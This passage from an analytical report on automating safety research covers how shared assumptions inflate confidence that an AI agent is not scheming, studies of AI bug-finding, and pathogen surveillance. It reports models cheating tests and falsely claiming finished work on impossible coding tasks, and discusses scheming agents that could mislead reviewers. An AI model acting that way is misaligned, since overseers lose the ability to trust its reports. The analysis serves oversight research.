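0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

A safe agent is therefore 2.5 times as likely to pass as a scheming one (0.9 / 0.36). If the developers treat the ten results as independent, they will raise 2.5 to the tenth power, get about 9,500, and conclude that the chance of scheming is about 1 in 9,500.

But the assumption is either true for all ten papers or false for all ten. If q is the chance that it is false, and n is the number of tests passed, the odds that the agent is scheming are:

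q + (1 − q) / 3ⁿ

The 3 means that a safe agent is three times as likely to pass as a schemer is when the assumption is true. For ten tests, the odds of scheming are almost exactly 0.1 to 1, or a probability of about 1 in 11.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the results were independent | Actual chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% |

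None of the papers contains a mistake, and the developers would be right to believe any one of them. But they wrongly count the same 10% doubt as ten separate doubts. A thousand more papers of this kind would still leave the chance of scheming at about 9%, while a single study that reduced q to 1% would lower it to about 1%.

This suggests that developers should look for shared assumptions and test them, which fits well with Carlsmith's plan. But they can only test assumptions they have noticed. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. They suggest mapping such links with methods borrowed from forecasting and safety engineering. Developers could instead ask an agent to choose a few key papers, but then they would have to trust its choice.

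### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why both kinds of error would be harder to spot in automated research than in human research.

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training are more likely than people from different backgrounds to make the same mistake. Agents can also produce so much research that links between papers become harder to see and reviewers have to rush. A safety argument for a superintelligence may depend on ideas that no person can follow.

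The paper reports that current models misbehave on difficult work. When given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that approval is a poor guide to honesty. However, testers caught the behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. It doesn't measure whether more errors survive review in AI research than in human research. The argument about training on approval is still persuasive, because it applies wherever reviewers have consistent blind spots.

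Science usually recovers from errors like these. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to give it up. Correction works well where ideas are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. Developers can't rely on it for an overall safety assessment, because testing the assessment would mean releasing the AI, which is unsafe to do even once if the AI is misaligned.

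Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real chance to take over to see what it does, but he points out that evidence often supports predictions about things nobody has tried. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident that he won't stab them, even before handing him a butcher's knife. The comparison is limited because we also know how people like Bob behave with knives, and we have no such record for a new kind of AI. Ordinary trial and error can still correct mistakes in most individual experiments, so the danger depends on how much of the safety assessment rests on the step that nobody can safely test.

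### Conceptual work inside ordinary science

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay thought he had drawn the line between normal science and conceptual research in the wrong place. One had tried to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader believes the lower figure measures how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. Whoever used it for reabsorption had assumed that the cells take most of the chemical back in, when much of it drifts away.

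Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. To solve the puzzle, someone has to ask whether one of the experiments measures what people think it does. The reader argued that ordinary science depends on such questions all the time, so an AI that learns only from experimental results might not become a good scientist. Some well-known alignment experiments might also fail to measure what people think they do.

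Carlsmith replied that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but that his categories are about evaluation. Scientists could probably test an AI's suggestion that the lower figure measured something else. The reader wasn't satisfied. A person can usually check a flaw that an AI points out in a paper, but has no similar way to check its claim that nothing is missing. A system could therefore be right about every problem it raised and still overlook the most important ones.

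Carlsmith answered that, if the AI isn't scheming, this is much like getting AI to suggest good ideas in any other field, and that companies will want to solve it. The reader roughly agreed, but thought the solution might require methods very different from today's, which would make evidence from current models less useful.

The reader's point about missing problems matters most for the safety assessment. Developers reading the ten papers would want to know whether anything connects them, and they couldn't check an agent's answer of "no".

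### Whether success carries over

Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to begin with empirical work, and they list his idea of studying how AI behaviour carries over between tasks as one possible solution. The two sides disagree about how far success on tasks that people can check is evidence of success on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks enough experiments could make it strong evidence. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task unless they can judge performance on that task.

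For example, developers might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Another of Carlsmith's readers raised a similar problem with the physics levels. An AI might learn to produce answers that look good to people. This would work at levels 1 and 2 but fail at level 3, even if the AI wasn't scheming.

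Some experimental evidence comes from simpler tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One version was trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with its replies scored by a second model trained on human preferences. On one test of conversation, the original model scored 4%, the mathematics version 30% and the conversation version 61%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, also scored 30%. Transfer in the other direction was nearly complete, with the conversation version scoring 79% on a mathematics test and the mathematics version 80%.

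Practice on checkable problems therefore helped a lot with open-ended ones, but the benefit levelled off. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because another language model judged the conversations and may have rewarded the same qualities as the model used in training. More importantly, people judge conversation fairly well, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Those tasks would also lack reliable scores to train on.

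A better test would use questions that are hard for the reviewers but have answers that someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research finished after the AI's training data ended, and problems that only specialists can judge. Developers could train an AI on crisp tasks and easier judgements, then test it on harder judgements from these sources. Some should require the AI to estimate an overall probability from a collection of results that share a hidden assumption. Reviewers who didn't know the answers would accept or reject the AI's work before anyone compared it with the known answers.

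The scoring would have to separate being right from being convincing. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) recommends a similar separation for training on open-ended tasks, where a single score can mix up whether an answer is valid, whether it does what the user asked, and how well it is presented.

Carlsmith's view would gain a lot of support if the AI stayed accurate and well calibrated as the questions got harder, and was often right where the reviewers were wrong. If reviewers kept approving its work while its accuracy fell, that would be strong evidence for Bowkis and colleagues, because the false acceptance rate would be rising where people most needed it to stay low.

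A good result would be less conclusive than a bad one, because the test only includes questions whose answers someone can check. It might also not hold for later models. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said he expects a "phase shift" when models become more intelligent than people. Developers would therefore have to repeat the test for each new generation of AI, and specialists who knew the answers would become harder to find.

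## Finding and fixing software flaws

For many software flaws, an input that crashes the program proves that the flaw exists. Software defence is therefore one of the easiest kinds of safety work to check, and it has attracted some of the largest tests of AI. If specialised systems can take over any kind of safety work, they should be able to take over this kind. It is less clear whether those systems need a general model inside them.

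### The AI Cyber Challenge

The biggest such contest was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US health research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *SoK*. The group includes the leader of the winning team and some of the organisers, so they know the contest well but have a stake in how it looks.

Teams competed to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours and nobody could intervene. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 to spend on language models.

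The systems examined widely used open-source programs written in C or Java, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. The organisers planted the flaws, writing most of them by hand so that a language model couldn't have learned them from its training data. In some challenges, a system had to search a whole program. In others, it received a recent change to the code and had to work out whether the change had introduced a flaw.

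To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing, and the organisers had to be able to reproduce the result. The input had to go through a "harness", a small program that feeds data into one part of the software. The organisers supplied the harnesses, which removed some of the difficult work.

A patch was valid only if the program still built, passed its functional tests, and no longer crashed on any input known to trigger the flaw. These inputs included ones found by the organisers and the other teams, so a system couldn't succeed by blocking only its own crashing input.

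A patch earned up to 6 points, a proof up to 2, and a correct verdict on someone else's bug report up to 1. Teams could also gain or lose points by matching proofs, patches and reports that concerned the same flaw. Patches, proofs and verdicts lost value over time:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

A patch submitted halfway through the allotted time therefore earned 4.5 points. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of accurate submissions:

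1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. The organisers kept the penalty mild to encourage experiments, but a busy developer would be much less tolerant of errors.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Sources give two sets of percentages because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70, then corrected it to 63. The systems found 86% and patched 68% of the corrected total, or 77% and 61% of the old one. The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws the systems identified. They patched 80% of those.

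The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 such flaws and 11 patches for them, whereas Zhang and colleagues count 25 and 12, and neither explains the difference.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, which is not the cost of a successful fix. According to Zhang and colleagues, the seven teams together spent about $355,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. One good system would cost less per flaw, because the teams were all looking for the same flaws.

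### What a fuzzer could find alone

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It doesn't need a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran one on the contest's software for up to six hours per run, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They used only harnesses that led to a flaw and gave the fuzzer three tries, so it would probably have found fewer under contest conditions.

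The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy for fuzzers to find because they wanted to test patching. Fuzzers may find a smaller share of the flaws in real software, since developers have run fuzzers on many important programs for years.

The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these finds to language models. Some flaws appear only when the program opens a valid PDF or spreadsheet. Random changes tend to break such a file before it reaches the flaw, but a language model can work out the format from the code and write a suitable file. However, 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges that gave the system a recent change to inspect, so the models did best when the search was already narrow.

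Both the fuzzer and the finalists failed on two other flaws because these involved encryption or similar calculations, which language models kept getting wrong. Conventional software could have done the calculations, so these failures are a reason to give a general model better tools.

The finalists relied on language models to different degrees. 42-b3yond-6ug used mostly fuzzing and conventional program analysis, with language models for supporting tasks such as suggesting starting inputs. It came second at finding flaws, with 70.1 points against 79.6 for Team Atlanta, the overall winner. But the two highest scores for finding flaws in Java went to Theori and a team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which both used language models much more heavily. Trail of Bits came second overall without using the most expensive reasoning models. It used cheaper models for small, well-defined tasks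 instead.

Reliability affected the ranking more than any of these choices, so the ranking is a poor guide to which kind of AI is best at security. Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points, Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third of seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after they had stopped. Another system crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system which reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

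All seven entrants were specialised systems, but they were built largely on general models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two teams fine-tuned open models for the contest, but only Team Atlanta used the result, a version of Meta's Llama that fetched relevant code for a patching agent. Fine-tuning was costly and its results were uncertain, while every team had free credits for commercial models, so the contest gave them little reason to try it. The shortage of specialised models reflects those incentives more than what such models could do.

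The contest doesn't show how much autonomy the work requires either, because the rules forbade human help. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In ordinary software development, a person could review each patch before anyone used it, and the system would only have to return the code.

### Patches that pass every test

Zhang and colleagues also compared MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent designed for security, with Claude Code, a general programming agent, on all 63 flaws. Both used the same general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and received the crashing inputs, so neither had to find the flaws. The researchers tested the patches automatically, and two people then independently reviewed those that passed.

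| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly patched | 31 | 33 |
| Patches that passed the automatic tests | 57 | 53 |
| Of those, patches that failed human review | 26 | 20 |
| Chance that a passing patch was correct | 54% | 62% |
| Cost of using the model | $222 | $120 |

The security-specific agent fixed two fewer flaws at nearly twice the cost. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment gives no evidence that specialising the software around the model helped. Both agents used the same model, so the experiment didn't test whether specialising the model would help. The model dates from February 2025, so current agents would probably fix more of the flaws.

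How often the patches failed human review matters more than the gap between the agents. If a developer had trusted the tests, about four in ten of the patches they accepted would have been wrong. This is not the tests' false acceptance rate, which also depends on how many wrong patches the tests rejected.

Some of the wrong patches hid a crash without removing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. Another wrong patch fixed a crash in an image program but made the program produce the wrong colours at the edges, and another fixed a flaw but caused a memory leak. Correctly patching one flaw in Wireshark required knowing how a standard for industrial cameras assigns memory addresses.

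The camera example somewhat supports the argument that this work needs broad knowledge. Crashes look similar in many programs, but a fix has to preserve whatever the program is supposed to do, which could be almost anything. A narrow model for finding crashes is therefore more plausible than one for fixing them.

Tougher automatic tests can help. Shellphish, another finalist, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and all the patches it submitted were accurate, compared with 84% of Team Atlanta's. But Shellphish earned less than a third as many patching points as Team Atlanta, and Zhang and colleagues think it may have happened to patch easier flaws. DARPA's total of 43 patched flaws also depends on automatic tests, so it may include some patches that a careful reviewer would have rejected.

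### Small models and isolated code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not release to the public because of the risk of misuse. It also launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD.

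The same month, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argued that much of this work didn't need such an advanced model. Fort founded AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. AISLE gave eight cheap models, most of them open, code containing flaws that Mythos had found. All eight found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another declared the code robust.

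This mainly tested size and price, because most of the models were general-purpose. The closest to a specialised one was Codestral, Mistral's programming model, which found the FreeBSD flaw but misread the OpenBSD code.

The main criticism of the test is that AISLE did the searching in advance. It isolated the relevant code from an entire operating system and explained where the data came from. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt even suggested what kind of arithmetic to consider. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 whole files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

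Another problem is false alarms. After a reader reported that one of the models still flagged the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE tested six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 trials on the original code but wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

A false alarm rate that high would make a scanner useless by itself. If one function in 1,000 contained a flaw, a model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 666 false alarms for each real flaw. Most sound code would probably cause fewer false alarms than code that had just been repaired, but even at a much lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber real flaws.

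Fort replied that this is why the system around the model matters. He argues that a good system narrows the search before the model analyses the code and filters out false alarms afterwards. He had said from the start that the experiment didn't test searching a whole program. AISLE says outsiders have confirmed more than 180 of its findings. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos found one.

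The curl result is good evidence that AISLE's system works, though it covers only one program. The system combines fine-tuned open models with commercial ones, so its success doesn't show that small or specialised models would be enough. AISLE benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos, and Anthropic has the opposite incentive.

None of these studies compares a specialised model with a general one on an equal budget. The closest is the ZGCM Team's test of searching compiled programs, but finding a function from its description is easier than finding a flaw nobody has described.

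Researchers could run the swap test on systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, because the finalists are releasing them as open-source software. They could replace the general model in one system with a model trained only for security, run both versions on the same flaws, and have people review the patches. For now, the evidence supports using fuzzers for many flaws that cause crashes, and specialised systems that contain general models for much of the rest.

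### Results in real software

After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, and had earned $830,000. The teams had to adapt their systems to write readable reports and accept a wider range of inputs. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical device software, because its original system worked on source code and device software usually comes only in compiled form.

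Project Glasswing has operated on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project, and these totals now also include findings from Anthropic's other models. Openwall (2026) recorded the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
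| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws also grew. Anthropic reported about 150 more flaws a week over this period, while maintainers, the people who look after the programs, patched about 23 a week. These figures are net of some duplicates and withdrawn reports that Anthropic has since removed from its totals.

By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them for Anthropic and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers don't need to fix all 6,009, because the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that they may choose not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check.

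The results are worse for curl. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's developers had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They confirmed six vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and decided that the other 19 reports weren't vulnerabilities. Curl is unusually well tested, so flaws are rare and a larger share of alarms will be false. But the result shows that the 94% figure wouldn't apply everywhere, particularly to reports nobody had checked first.

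VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls the project a "staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 fixes. This seems too harsh, because the ledger is probably incomplete. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes, and VulnCheck itself has found 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates is also misleading, because nobody has yet checked most of them. VulnCheck's complaint about repetition is more convincing, since 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates. Anthropic has withdrawn another 419.

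Organisations that control their own software have patched flaws much faster. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* says that users of a commercial Anthropic product patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla used Mythos too, so the delays in open-source projects can't be due only to weaknesses in the model. Many of those projects depend on a few overworked maintainers.

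The project is evidence that a general model can find many real flaws when it can run programs and test its ideas. It doesn't show that a general model was necessary, because Anthropic didn't publish a comparable search by specialised models.

### Sorting the subtasks

Software defence includes at least six subtasks, and they differ more than the field's reputation for checkable work suggests.

| Subtask | Verifiability | Breadth | Required autonomy | What could do it |
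|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | High if the flaw causes a crash, otherwise medium | Low for many crashes, medium for errors in a program's logic | Medium | Fuzzers for many crashes; specialised systems with general models for more |
| Confirmation | High with a crashing input, low without one | Low with a crashing input, medium without one | Low | Conventional software if there is a crash; otherwise people with AI help |
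| Patching | Medium | Medium | Low | Specialised systems with general models, plus human review |
| Judging severity | Low | Medium | Low | People with AI help |
| Redesign | Low | High | Medium | People, with tools for the parts they can specify |
| Getting fixes installed | Medium | Medium | Medium | Mostly people and ordinary software |

These grades are judgements, and the breadth column is the least certain because nobody has run the swap test. Search gets a medium grade for autonomy because a system has to run many experiments but can run them in a closed environment with no access to anyone's live software.

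The grade for search applies to the flaws a system finds, not to a claim that none remain. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. If AISLE can find six flaws in a program where Mythos found one, a search by either system that finds nothing is weak evidence that the program is safe.

A bug report is easy to confirm when it includes a crashing input, because anyone can run the program again, but failing to crash a program doesn't prove that it is sound. The AI Cyber Challenge also tested systems on 13 reports that came without a crashing input, eight of which were genuine. Among the teams that relied on a language model's judgement, the best two gave 10 and 9 correct verdicts, hardly better than the 8 they would have got by calling every report genuine. Two teams that mostly waited for a crashing input made no mistakes, but one judged seven reports and the other only one.

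Severity depends on how people use the software as well as on the code. A flaw in a rarely used feature may hardly matter on a laptop but be serious in a hospital device that depends on that feature. Anthropic's dashboard therefore keeps separate severity ratings from its model, the outside firm and the maintainer. VulnCheck points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws. That count is a poor measure of the others' severity, because the project aimed to fix flaws before attackers could use them.

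Redesign means changing a program so that a whole class of flaws can't occur. The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded repairs to individual flaws, so it provides little evidence about redesign. The nearest example came from the program shadowsocks-libev, where one large function contained the same mistake in five places. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five, including ones they hadn't managed to trigger.

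A redesign would go further, for instance by rewriting the program in a language that prevents such mistakes. AI could do much of the rewriting, but people would still have to work out which of the old program's behaviours its users depend on, and these may not appear in any test.

Finally, a patch has to be installed before it protects anyone. Checking which version a computer runs is easy, but factories and hospitals often use customised equipment on which patches are hard to test or can't be installed at all. The contest's systems can help because the contest required them to validate their own repairs. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the operators DARPA approached didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others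 wanted the help but couldn't get permission.

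## Detecting pathogens and designing countermeasures

Protecting people from a new disease takes many steps, so a specialised model that excels at one may save little time if the next takes a year. Someone has to collect samples, sequence them, notice something odd, confirm it and decide what to do, while others design, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug. People still expect specialised models to be enough in biology more often than in any other field, because it has AlphaFold and many of its problems mainly involve one kind of data, such as genetic sequences.

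### Reading everything in a sample

Most laboratories look for viruses with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until a machine can detect it. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares this to searching a document for one word. PCR is quick and cheap, but someone has to choose the target in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or nasal swabs, so it can detect a virus nobody thought to look for.

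SecureBio, a US nonprofit, runs one of the largest such efforts, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. By March 2026, SecureBio and its partners had published 1.3 trillion sequencing reads from wastewater, and SecureBio's staff had collected over 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston (SecureBio, 2026). The partners had detected measles 21 times, including a single case in the sewage of more than a million people, but didn't know how many cases they had missed.

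Sensitivity is hard to estimate because it varies so much between laboratories and sewer systems. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared studies after adjusting for how many people were infected. If 1% of a population caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus's share of the sequencing reads ranged from 0.38 to 240 per billion. At the low end, a sample with a billion reads would probably contain none from the virus.

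Laboratories can improve the odds of detection with chemical probes that capture the genetic material of chosen viruses. Grimm and colleagues estimated that a panel of such probes would make it 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 before it had infected 0.01% of people. But the probes may make it harder to find unexpected viruses, which is the purpose of metagenomics.

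Sequencing has become affordable. The Nucleic Acid Observatory put the price at under $1,000 per billion read pairs (two short stretches from the ends of one fragment), an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. IFP estimates that a federal system for the whole United States would cost up to $100 million a year.

The main weakness is now speed. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to 3, and to process 80 billion read pairs a week. If infections double every four days, about a seventh as many people are infected when the result arrives 11 days sooner. Most of the improvement will come from faster transport, laboratory automation and better use of computers, which need little new research.

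### How a model flags the unfamiliar

Software can easily compare each genetic fragment with a database of known pathogens, but a new pathogen may not be in the database. One alternative is to train a model on genetic sequences from ordinary sewage and look for fragments to which it assigns low probability. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) did this in *METAGENE-1*, training a specialised model of 7 billion parameters on over 1.5 trillion base pairs (the "letters" of genetic code), mostly from wastewater in California and Missouri.

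The model works like a language model, but reads only genetic sequences. Software cuts each fragment into short pieces, and the model learns to predict each piece from the ones before it. Its surprise at a fragment of n pieces is the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. Ordinary sewage fragments had an average loss of 1.24, or a typical probability of 29%. Random sequences averaged 5.83, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues flagged any sequence with a loss above 3.

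A model trained on sewage has an advantage over a database because it can learn that many unknown fragments are always there. About 41% of the fragments in the training data matched no known organism, so a rule that flagged everything unknown would be useless.

The evidence that the model can spot a new virus is weak. Liu and colleagues tested it on random sequences and on human and mouse DNA, not on unfamiliar viruses. Human DNA is harmless and common in sewage, yet it also produced a high loss, meaning the model predicted it poorly, so high loss is a poor guide to danger. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of foreign fragments it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, was between 0.91 and 0.94. If it caught nearly all the foreign fragments, it must also have flagged roughly 11% to 20% of the ordinary ones. In a sample with a billion read pairs, that would mean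 more than 100 million false flags. A stricter threshold would help, but a real new virus would probably resemble its relatives and so produce a lower loss than random DNA does.

In a separate test of distinguishing human viruses from everything else, the model scored 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best of four other models scored 88, but those were also specialised models of genetic sequences, so this wasn't a swap test. The answers counted as correct came from matching fragments to known viruses, so the result mainly shows that the model can recognise what a database already contains.

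SecureBio's working system relies on more conventional software at this step. *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes one program that raises an alert for known pathogens of concern and another that flags reads with signs of genetic engineering. As the volume of data grew, there was a risk of more flagged reads than experts could check. SecureBio now gives the flagged reads first to leading general models, along with notes on each read, a tool for searching genetic databases and clear criteria. The models settle the obvious cases, which has cut the experts' work by about 80%.

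Ordinary programs therefore do the narrow part, and a general model does the part that used to need expert judgement. But SecureBio doesn't report how well a specialised model would have performed, or how often the general models dismissed something important.

### One real event in 100,000 samples

As with flaws in code, most alarms will be false if real events are rare enough, even with a very good test. Suppose that one sample in 100,000 contains a dangerous new pathogen, and that a test always detects it. The test has a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it correctly clears 99.9% of the samples without the pathogen. The expected number of false alarms is:

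99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

With one real alarm and about 100 false ones, each alarm has roughly a 1% chance of being real. This is the acceptance formula with a very small p. Retesting the flagged samples with a second, equally specific test would leave about 0.1 false alarms, and an alarm confirmed by the second test would have a 91% chance of being real.

The second test only helps this much if its errors differ from those of the first. If someone contaminated a sample in the laboratory, both tests could correctly detect the contaminant even though it isn't present in the city. Confirmation may therefore require a person to collect a fresh sample from the same place.

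Real systems already do far better than 99.9% on individual reads. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* reports that early software raised 14 alerts on 35 billion read pairs. Thirteen were false alarms that reviewers could quickly dismiss, and one was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. At that rate, 80 billion read pairs a week would produce about 30 false alarms, which a small team could handle. But the low number of false alarms doesn't show how many engineered viruses the software would miss.

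Confirmation is harder for a virus that laboratories rarely test for. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes how the company Biobot sequenced 579 wastewater samples from 14 sites around the 2026 World Cup. Samples from one site repeatedly contained rubella fragments. The amount stayed flat rather than rising or falling as it would in an outbreak, the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain, and a nearby facility made rubella products. The facility was the most likely source, but nobody could confirm this properly because there was no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater. For a new virus, someone would first have to design the test.

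### Deciding what an alert means

Biobot took less than 12 hours on average to tell its partners about a worrying result. Health departments then wanted to know how much to trust a faint signal, what a positive result meant and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus and Harrison now think the response needs more investment than sequencing does.

*Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reached a similar conclusion and found no standard way for officials to decide whether an alert should worry them and what to do next. In 2025, a contractor reported a sequence from US wastewater that combined parts of the COVID-19 virus with apparently synthetic material, and couldn't rule out something malicious. The contractor's report reached health officials just before a holiday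 weekend. It was full of jargon and didn't explain how the sample was collected. Even with urgent help from experts, the officials needed several days to find out that the sequence was a laboratory contaminant.

Their other examples show why this step is so broad. Anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, would not be surprising, because the bacterium is common in the soil there. Japanese encephalitis in Miami would need investigating, and Nipah virus in Nashville would most likely be a laboratory error. In 2024, several sites reported H5 bird flu in sewage, and investigators eventually traced it to milk processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles. A model that knew only genetic sequences could have identified the virus but could not have helped trace it to those sources.

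A general model might help officials decide how to respond to an alert, since it can draw on some knowledge of soil bacteria, dairies and public communication. It would only need to give advice, because officials have the authority to act. But the advice would be hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a city had ignored a real alert or closed its schools over a false one.

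Early warning is also more useful for some diseases than others. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, modelled several kinds of surveillance and found that environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest. Its lead shrank if a disease spread very easily or caused obvious symptoms. The case for environmental sampling is therefore strongest for diseases that spread without obvious symptoms, but officials would also find those outbreaks the hardest to believe in if the only evidence were a few traces in sewage.

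### Designing proteins

Specialised models have their best results in the next step. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends largely on the shape into which the chain folds. Working out one shape in the laboratory used to take months or years and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold, which learned from shapes that scientists had already measured, has now predicted more than 200 million, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

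Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. The designer picks a target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus, and a model generates a shape that should fit against it. A model then chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor checks the result, and the laboratory makes only the most promising candidates. Antibodies are harder to design than simpler binding proteins because the loops that grip the target are flexible.

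In 2025, Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies designed by its model Chai-2 bound to their targets. It tried up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of them. If every design had the same 16% chance, all 20 would fail for only about 3% of targets. Success therefore depends heavily on the target, and a new virus could easily have a difficult one. Chai sells its technology and chose the targets itself, but the results came from laboratory tests, which are less likely than another model to pass a design that doesn't work.

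Other models predict how a virus might change, which helps people choose vaccines that will keep working. An early example is EVEscape, which researchers at Harvard and Oxford published in 2023. It combines evolutionary records with information about how antibodies recognise a viral protein. Although it used only sequences from before 2020, it predicted the mutations of the COVID-19 pandemic about as accurately as large laboratory experiments did. The researchers could check its predictions against mutations that appeared during the pandemic, but they won't be able to do this for a virus that hasn't yet spread.

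### General models directing specialised ones

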